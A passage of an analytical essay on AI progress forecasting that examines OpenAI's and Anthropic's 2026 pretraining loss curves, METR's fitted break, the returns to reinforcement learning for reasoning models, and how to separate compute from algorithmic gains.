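The reply about memory and model size also argues that GPT-4.5 covered only a small part of the planned growth. It projects that the largest training systems of 2028 to 2030 will have 120 to 250 times the computing power of those available for GPT-4.5, and says it isn't convincing to judge the effect of such an increase from a much smaller one. That is fair, but under the scaling law, with the constants used above, another hundredfold increase beyond GPT-4.5 lowers the loss by 0.051, barely more than the tenfold step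 that disappointed people.

People who expected short timelines only because pretraining runs were getting larger should therefore have lengthened them, and could have used the 2022 formula to do so before GPT-4.5 came out. People who also counted on better methods and RL should have responded to the disappointing runs by postponing their later dates a little and leaving their early dates almost unchanged.

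## What the pretraining losses published in 2026 show

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published pretraining losses for 13 of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, mainly to give developers a common measure on which to base shared safety limits. Outsiders did not have these figures during the arguments over GPT-4.5. The losses barely moved for most of three years, then fell steeply in 2026. Forecasters disagree about whether that fall reflects faster research, the release of a backlog, or a quirk of the measurement.

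### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Private code is a sensible choice because a model is less likely to have been trained on it than on text from the public web. Code also gives low losses because much of a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, is easy to predict. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values in Pachocki's essay. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the loss L: perplexity is e^L, and e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

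| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about three million times as probable (e^15).

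OpenAI's pretraining losses fell unevenly after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's losses hardly changed until GPT-5.3, so part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached in February 2025. The losses may have stayed flat because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from one base model, as outside tests suggest, and would therefore have the same pretraining loss.

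Pachocki links levels of loss to abilities, as the table shows, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4 with nearly the same pretraining loss, so a given loss doesn't correspond to a fixed set of abilities. The model with a loss of 0.76 also benefited from two years' progress in RL, and nobody knows how well it would have done in mathematics with 2023 post-training.

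The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to use for the same reason. It doesn't name a task, so no later result could clearly refute it. Pachocki also forecasts that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Researchers could at least check that forecast against later losses.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki admits with using loss to set limits. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, they are detached from the evaluations that people act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out data is small.

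### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after the essay appeared, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis of the figures. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

L(t) = c − 0.022 × (t − b) before the break

L(t) = c − 0.156 × (t − b) after it

Here t is the date in years, b is the date of the break, and c is the loss at that date. The usual way to find such a break is to try many dates, fit the best pair of lines for each, and keep the date with the smallest total squared error. In the best fit, b is in February 2026 and the second slope is 7.1 times the first.

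The bent line has four adjustable numbers (c, b and the two slopes) and a straight line has two, so researchers have to check that the bent line improves the fit enough to justify the extra two. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found that a single straight line described one of them best.

OpenAI's losses pass a rough version of that check. At the earlier rate, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 between February and November 2026. At the fitted rate, it fell by about 0.12, which is more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Something clearly changed, but it is much less clear that one steady rate replaced another. The second segment has so few points that one or two sudden drops would look much like a steep line. At least five of the 13 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before the break, so at most eight came after it,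 and they cover only nine months. Cotra and Denain also left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

The figure of seven is also sensitive to small errors, mainly because the earlier slope is so close to zero. If the measured loss of a model at one end of the earlier period were wrong by 0.02, the slope over those three-plus years would change by about 0.006 a year, and the ratio could be anywhere from 5.5 to 10. METR gives a range of four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

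The first segment also averages two quite different stretches. The line falls by roughly 0.07 over the whole segment, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. If the record started at GPT-4, the line would be almost flat and the ratio much larger.

The slopes are more useful for forecasting than their ratio. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's 0.68-to-0.70 range in five to six months at the new rate, or in about three years at the old one.

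### Four explanations of the break

**Faster algorithmic progress.** OpenAI may be finding better methods more quickly than before, perhaps with help from its own models. This explanation would shorten timelines most, since the process could continue and even speed up.

The forum user gw thinks public information already explains most of the jump as OpenAI working through a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, during which it acquired much more computing power than its pretraining used. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three to four months. That left time to scale up again, possibly in several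 overlapping runs.

gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly right, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out. It implies that plotting loss by release date makes steady research look uneven. Methods discovered in 2024 don't lower any loss on the chart until OpenAI trains a new base model with them. A better guide to the underlying pace would then be the average over the whole record. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to a loss of 0.76 in November 2026, that average is about 0.06 a year. Starting from GPT-4 instead, it is about 0.04. At those rates OpenAI would reach 0.70 in 12 to 18 months, which is slower than METR's second segment implies but much faster than its first.

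Recent models have probably seen a larger share of code in training, because developers have concentrated on programming. If so, they would predict OpenAI's code better without having improved as much at anything else. Toby Ord, who doubts that the curve's shape is real, raised this objection. Patel and Han (2026) avoided the problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a study of training methods. Their models had learned from different collections of text, so they compared scores on simple tasks instead of losses on one fixed dataset.

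Ivanov found some evidence that the choice of text matters less than this. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the main result was the same for each. This may not hold for OpenAI, because one company could change its training mix sharply in one year without disturbing a correlation across many companies' models. Losses on individual datasets also agreed less well than losses on the mixes, and OpenAI used a single source. One proposed remedy is the test in *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which measures loss on 546 kinds of text separately.

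Earlier OpenAI models may also have helped write some of the held-out code, which would be harder to detect. Newer models that produce similar code would then predict it unusually well. Testing the models on code from before 2022 would show whether this matters.

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens and a higher loss per token. Suppose it splits the held-out code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure). A loss of 0.90 per new token would then equal 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 per old token, and GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by 0.045 more than the chart shows. Spreading that extra improvement over the years before the break would raise the earlier slope from 0.022 to about 0.036 and lower METR's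 ratio from seven to about four.

But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall in 2026. It could only have made the years before the break look flatter than they were.

Random error from a small test set isn't enough to explain the break either. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the test had only 10,000 tokens (both figures are invented), the standard error of a model's average loss would be about 1.5/√10,000 = 0.015. The fall since February is eight times that. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which makes the true error larger, but testing every model on the same text cancels much of it. A small test set is more worrying if it is unrepresentative, for instance if most of it comes from a few projects that resemble the newer models' training data.

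| Explanation | What it predicts | Missing data that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithmic progress | The steep fall continues; each new recipe needs less compute for the same loss, by a growing margin | Training compute of each model; small test runs using the methods of successive quarters |
| Backlog of research and compute | One or two large drops, then a slower fall; no similar break where pretraining ran smoothly | Training compute; the dates when OpenAI found the methods; its next few base models |
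| More code in training | A sharp break on code and a weaker one on other text | Losses on prose, mathematics and other companies' code |
| Tokenizer or small test set | A smaller break once the measurement is corrected | Loss per character; a larger and more varied test set |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the older ones, larger runs would be enough to explain the break, but if they fell below it, better methods or data must have contributed. The plot couldn't show whether OpenAI found those methods in 2026 or had been accumulating them since 2024. To find out, OpenAI could use the same amount of compute to train a small model with its best recipe from each quarter, and see when the losses fell. These runs would cost little compared with a frontier model.

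On present evidence, a backlog probably explains most of the break. It fits the date and OpenAI's known troubles, and it requires no change in the pace of research. The tokenizer, the measurement fault critics have identified most clearly, exaggerates the contrast but didn't cause the fall. Faster research may account for some of the rest, and a second company's pretraining losses help to estimate how much.

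### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its earlier analysis, thinks Anthropic's loss has dropped faster in 2026 too, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason for the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

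The two curves don't show which company has the better base model, because each company used its own test data and the loss depends heavily on the text. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law had a floor of 1.69 on its data, while OpenAI's models score below 0.8 on OpenAI's code, and the same model could easily get both kinds of score. Differences in tokenizer also change the loss. The slopes aren't comparable either, because an advance that lowers the loss by 0.10 on one kind of text might lower it by 0.03 on another.

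A shared test dataset would solve most of this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put one together for all the leading companies fairly easily. The companies would also need to report loss per character or per byte, so that it didn't matter how each model splits up the text.

The timing of changes in the curves is easier to compare than the levels. If OpenAI's 2026 break came mainly from AI speeding up research, Anthropic's curve should show a clear break too, since METR credits AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the break came from a backlog, Anthropic's curve should be smoother, because its pretraining had no known interruption, and it is smoother. METR does see a slight steepening at Anthropic, so there may have been a modest speed-up at both companies, on top of OpenAI's recovery.

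### Why the capability indices show no break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI (described in Kinniment and colleagues' November update), shows a change in how fast finished models were improving at the time of OpenAI's break. A change might be expected if base models suddenly began to improve several times faster. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December. Techkoll reports that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research papers, and that the notes do not necessarily reflect the whole organisation's view.

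They hypothesize that a finished model's score depends on how well it predicts each token, which pretraining loss measures, and on how much it gains from producing many tokens to work through a problem, check the result and try again. Pretraining loss doesn't include that second ability, because it is measured on a base model that predicts the next token without thinking first. Pachocki, too, says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so the second ability raises scores on both.

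OpenAI's progress could therefore have changed its source without changing its pace. Suppose a company's index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, better use of tokens might supply 12 of them and better prediction 3, and in 2026 the proportions might reverse. The loss curve would then show a sharp break while the index kept rising along a straight line. (These numbers are invented.)

The opposite happened in 2024, which supports this account. As nostalgebraist observed, OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast that year, while its pretraining loss stayed flat. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica. Techkoll reports that Kaplan said large-scale RL at Anthropic similarly brought big gains on the ECI and other measures, but almost no change in loss. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration also fits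 this account, because it allowed models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

The hypothesis requires one source of progress to weaken at about the same time as the other strengthens. This coincidence is more likely than it sounds, because a company moves staff and compute to wherever they bring the largest gains. It might well return to pretraining just as gains from RL become harder to find.

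But the missing break has other possible explanations. Capability scores are noisy, and nine months is a short time. If better prediction had made the ECI rise 5 points a year faster, it would have gained less than 4 extra points since February. That is easy to miss when one model's score can differ by 2 points between versions of the index. Developers may also need time to learn how to post-train a stronger base model. Or Ord may be right, which would be the least welcome explanation for anyone who relies on the loss curve. If the newer models had merely become better at predicting OpenAI's code, there would be no reason to expect a break in a general index.

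Researchers could separate these explanations by giving OpenAI's old and new base models the same post-training, then testing them twice on the same problems, once with a low limit on output length and once with a high one. The 2026 models should have a large lead under the low limit if METR's researchers are right, and little advantage under either limit if the break is an artifact.

Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to treat loss as a measure of one contributor to progress. Ivanov's fit attributed about half of open-weight progress to that contributor. In the same fit, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Kaplan values loss more narrowly, as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

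Loss can also be a misleading measure of a single model's capability. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. The example is artificial, but a new training objective or an odd tokenizer might raise a company's measured loss in less obvious ways.

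### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the floor on loss (E in the scaling law) for OpenAI's code, so nobody knows how much of the removable loss a given fall eliminates. If the floor is 0.30, a model with a loss of 0.76 has 0.46 left to remove, and a fall to 0.70 removes 13% of it. If the floor is 0.65, only 0.11 is left, and the same fall removes more than half.

The scaling law turns these fractions into compute. The table uses the exponent from DeepMind's constants, −0.154, with three invented floors.

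| Floor | Effective compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute to go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.60 | 74 times | 21 times |
| 0.65 | 270 times | 170 times |

DeepMind fitted the exponent to other text and older methods, so these multiples are only illustrations. They still show why equal drops in loss don't mean equal progress. Reaching Pachocki's next window takes one ordinary step if the floor is low, but a bigger advance than the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 if the floor is high.

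A small fall in loss can also matter because it may come from the few tokens that are hard to predict. A good model already predicts most tokens in a program almost perfectly. Suppose that only 2% of tokens depend on understanding what the program does, and that a better model assigns each of those a probability of 50% instead of 10%. The average loss falls by 0.02 × ln 5, or about 0.03. That is a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, but it could be most of the improvement that matters to someone who wants working software. But a model could also lower its loss by 0.03 by learning one company's naming conventions, which would help only that company.

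The floor also limits how far anyone can extend METR's line. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would fall to 0.65 in about eight months and to zero in under five years, but zero loss is impossible on real text. The curve will therefore have to flatten at some point, even if research keeps accelerating. When it does, forecasters will need an estimate of the floor, or tests of what the models can do, to tell whether progress has slowed.

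## Whether reasoning models brought a one-time jump or a faster rate

OpenAI's loss curve doesn't capture most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and a much stronger one, o3, about three months later. Scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply, and forecasters had to decide whether this was a one-time jump, after which progress would return to its old pace, or a lasting increase in the pace.

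### How RL produces a reasoning model

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for RL on problems whose answers a program can check. At each training step, the model gets 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each, thinking for up to 12,288 tokens before it answers. A program marks every solution right (1) or wrong (0), and the algorithm subtracts the problem's average mark from each solution's mark. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

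The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Solutions that check a result or try a second approach are right more often, so training makes them more common, and answers grow longer. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off very long chains of thought to keep training stable.

A problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal, because every attempt's score then equals the average. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct solution less than 2% of the time. RL therefore works best on problems that the starting model already solves sometimes.

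### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, but in Lorica's figures their capability scores are 127 and 149. This 22-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it shows how much everything after pretraining can add to a model's capability.

OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has recently advanced by 16.6 points a year. The pace before reasoning models was about half that. At the earlier pace, a 22-point gain would have taken more than two and a half years.

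The comparison rules out better pretraining as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. o3 thinks for much longer than GPT-4o before it answers, and OpenAI trained it to choose when and how to use tools such as web search and Python. OpenAI also had nearly a year to improve the rest of its post-training, and some of o3's launch scores are disputed.

Later models are better evidence of whether the jump was a single event. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version that uses more compute on each answer, scores about 155 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI therefore gained about 6 points without better pretraining in the eight months after o3's release, or 9 a year. It had gained 22 in the previous eleven months. The estimate of 9 a year is rough because it rests on two models, and their scores may come from different versions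 of the index. But Ivanov's fit to open-weight models gives a similar figure, 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss.

On these figures, post-training brought one large jump and then a steady gain of 7 to 9 points a year. Before reasoning models, all sources of progress combined produced gains at about that rate.

### Epoch AI's curve-fitting study

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for the same pattern across many developers' models, using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

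| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | One change of pace, with no jump |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
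| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at a finite date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on later ones. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. This is called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI chose in advance to use the error over the following six months as its main measure.

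The study also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, so that a busy month of launches would not look like faster progress. Finally, it checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the days in the daily data, would change which explanation did best.

Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On each, reasoning models started above the other models' line and then improved about two to three times as fast. For time horizons, that would shorten a nine-month doubling time to between three and four and a half months. Several of the accelerating curves predicted individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

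WeirdML was the only one of the four metrics where a single line fit best. It sets tight limits on attempts and tools, and RL had not focused on working within them, which may be why progress there did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have detected only a large change. It also warned that the other three metrics focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply, and that progress may have sped up less on work whose answers are harder to check.

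The study is good evidence of a jump followed by a faster pace, but weaker evidence that the faster pace will last. Its reasoning models cover only about a year and a half, during which developers were increasing RL compute far faster than they could sustain. The steeper trend could therefore be a one-time increase spread over those eighteen months.

### Why the first scale-up was cheap

Developers could increase RL compute so fast because they started with so little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

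Ord works out what such steps cost. Suppose that RL begins at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the cost of training, and the third multiplies it by more than five. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the model already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord estimates that by October 2025 the industry had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by nearly a million.

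Ord also argues that each increase in RL compute improves performance only a little. In OpenAI's announcement of o1, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute per answer. At the first rate, going from 20% to 80% would take several thousand times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3, where the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, suggests it would take nearly 10,000 times as much. So by Ord's rule, multiplying RL compute by k improves scores about as much as making answers √k times as long.

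One comparison between models fits this rule, and a second might. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and o3 had ten times as much RL training. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, but this fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, and OpenAI has not said that it did.

Ord concludes, from a longer chain of estimates, that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so this would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips. One reason for the poor returns is that RL gives the model only a single score for a long solution, while pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token.

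### Better training or longer answers

RL improves a model in two ways that require very different amounts of compute. It makes the model better at a given answer length, and it lets the model make good use of much longer answers. Ord finds that the second effect was larger in the first reasoning models. In one example, RL notably improved performance at a fixed number of tokens, but the ability to use chains of thought about 30 times as long improved it much more.

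A developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and serving it for a year costs $200 million (both figures are invented). Spending 1% of the training budget on RL adds a one-time $1 million, while making answers 30 times as long raises the serving bill to $6 billion a year. A benchmark chart that leaves out the cost of answers makes the whole gain in scores look like an improvement in the model.

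Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long inference costs stay high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, because chips get cheaper, models learn to reason more concisely, and developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer disappears in about a year and a half to two years. Models that learn by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the saving outside benchmarks may be smaller.

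Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance improved more than twice as steeply with their own recipe as with an older standard one, though at much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI's recipe has improved as much, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold, and RL compute would be as productive as longer answers.

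I find no published curve since o3's that would settle the figure.

The argument's premise that pretraining had stalled is also out of date. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, and a developer that spends ten times as much on pretraining can spend ten times as much on RL while keeping the ratio between them the same.

### Ceilings on RL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how scores rise during RL. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

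R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. As an example, the ceiling can be set at 61%, which the paper's best recipe reached, with made-up values of 25% for the start, 5,000 GPU-hours for the midpoint and 2 for B. The score is then 43% at 5,000 hours, 54% at 10,000, 59% at 20,000 and 60% at 40,000, so the last doubling adds very little even though it uses the most compute.

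Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

However, the ceiling is specific to one recipe, one model and one set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer chains of thought slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and a larger model beat the smaller one's score with a sixth of the RL compute. If a developer keeps changing these things, its overall progress can stay steady even though each run follows an S-curve and flattens.

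Early results seldom show how close performance is to a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to two reinforcement learning runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. They then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were also less reliable than those for mathematics.

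Pretraining also affects the returns to RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess as a small test case where they could control both pretraining and RL. At a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during RL. If language models behave the same way, the better base models of 2026 should have made RL more productive again.

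### Does RL add abilities?

Whether RL can keep improving one base model depends partly on whether it teaches the model new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They compare models by pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. RL-trained models score higher when N is small, but base models often catch up when N is large. The lines of reasoning that the trained models use also appear among the base model's samples. On this view, the base model sets an upper bound, and RL gives one jump toward it.

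RL training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@1,024. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@1,024 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes. In mathematics, pass@1,024 usually fell as pass@1 rose. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 44% chance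 of being absent from all 16. They also show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

Other researchers think RL can go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when models train on a planned sequence of tasks. Pass rates at large N can also overstate what a base model can do, because in a thousand attempts it can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accepts these rates as a natural proxy but warns against treating them as a perfect measure.

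The distinction matters less for a forecast than it seems to. Few people can use a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, because outside mathematics and code they have no easy way to tell which answer is right. Errors also compound over a long task, so a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time finishes only about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each step to 98%, the model finishes about two times in three, even though it has learned no new steps. This may be why Epoch AI finds that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking.

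If RL mainly makes existing skills reliable, as Yue and colleagues' result suggests, its gains on any one base model must shrink as those skills approach perfect reliability. Further progress would then need better pretraining or another source of new skills. The researchers also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new skills. But distillation can't advance the frontier by itself, because someone has to build the stronger model first.

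### What to infer from a new training method

When a new method produces a large jump, a forecaster should first check how much of the training budget it used. A method that uses 1% as much compute as pretraining can be scaled up tenfold about twice before it matches pretraining, so more rapid gains are likely soon, and the forecaster should expect near-term milestones earlier. That limit is also a reason not to extrapolate the fast rate for many years.

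Whether the faster pace continues makes a large difference to timelines. A hypothetical milestone 40 ECI points away would take 2.4 years to reach at 16.6 points a year and 4.8 years at half that pace. If the fast pace lasted one more year and then halved, it would take 3.8 years.

Several later results would suggest a jump was one-time. Each new model from the same base would gain less than the last, even with much more RL. Competitors would make a similar jump when they adopted the method, then slow down. Scores at a fixed answer length would stop rising, so further gains would come only from longer and more expensive answers. The general indices would return to their old slope within a year or so of RL compute catching up with pretraining compute, unless pretraining had improved.

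Growth in the indices has not slowed so far. nostalgebraist finds that the frontier's ECI slope has stayed roughly constant since it doubled in 2024, although RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute at xAI by mid-2025. But OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly just as RL was ceasing to be easy to scale up, so the steady slope doesn't show that RL alone could have sustained the faster pace. The gain of 7 to 9 points a year at a fixed loss is a better guide to what post-training still adds. If that gain fell toward zero in 2027 models, the faster pace would depend almost entirely on pretraining.

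## Separating the effect of compute from better methods

GPT-4o and o3 made an unusually clean comparison because their base models predicted text about equally well. Most new models differ from their predecessors in training compute, data, architecture, post-training and harness at once, and developers seldom publish the compute. Outsiders therefore have to make assumptions to divide the combined gain between more compute and better methods. Published estimates of how much methods improve each year range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

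### One gain, two explanations

Suppose a laboratory spent $100 million training its last model, and its new model is as good as one trained with the old methods on ten times the compute. (The figures are invented.) Two very different explanations are consistent with this result.

| Explanation | Physical compute | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute | Cost of the new run | Cost of repeating the gain |
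|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same methods | 10× | 1× | 10× | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Same compute, methods ten times as efficient | 1× | 10× | 10× | $100 million | $100 million, if researchers find another tenfold improvement |

The benchmark scores are the same in both rows. They would also be the same with five times the compute and methods twice as efficient.

A longer record of results doesn't by itself separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, while methods have also improved steadily. Because both rose together, researchers can fit a curve that attributes the gains to either one. They can separate the two effects only by studying models that broke the pattern, such as small models trained late in the period,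 or by running their own experiments.

Separating compute from methods matters because money, chips and electricity limit the growth of compute. Methods have no such obvious limit, and could improve faster if AI does more of the research, as METR believes it does at Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether automated research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. It did so in 49% of simulations overall, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive, and estimate that the recent effect is about 9%, though rising.

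### Fitting a time trend to old models

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took DeepMind's scaling law and let the calendar year stand in for better methods:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

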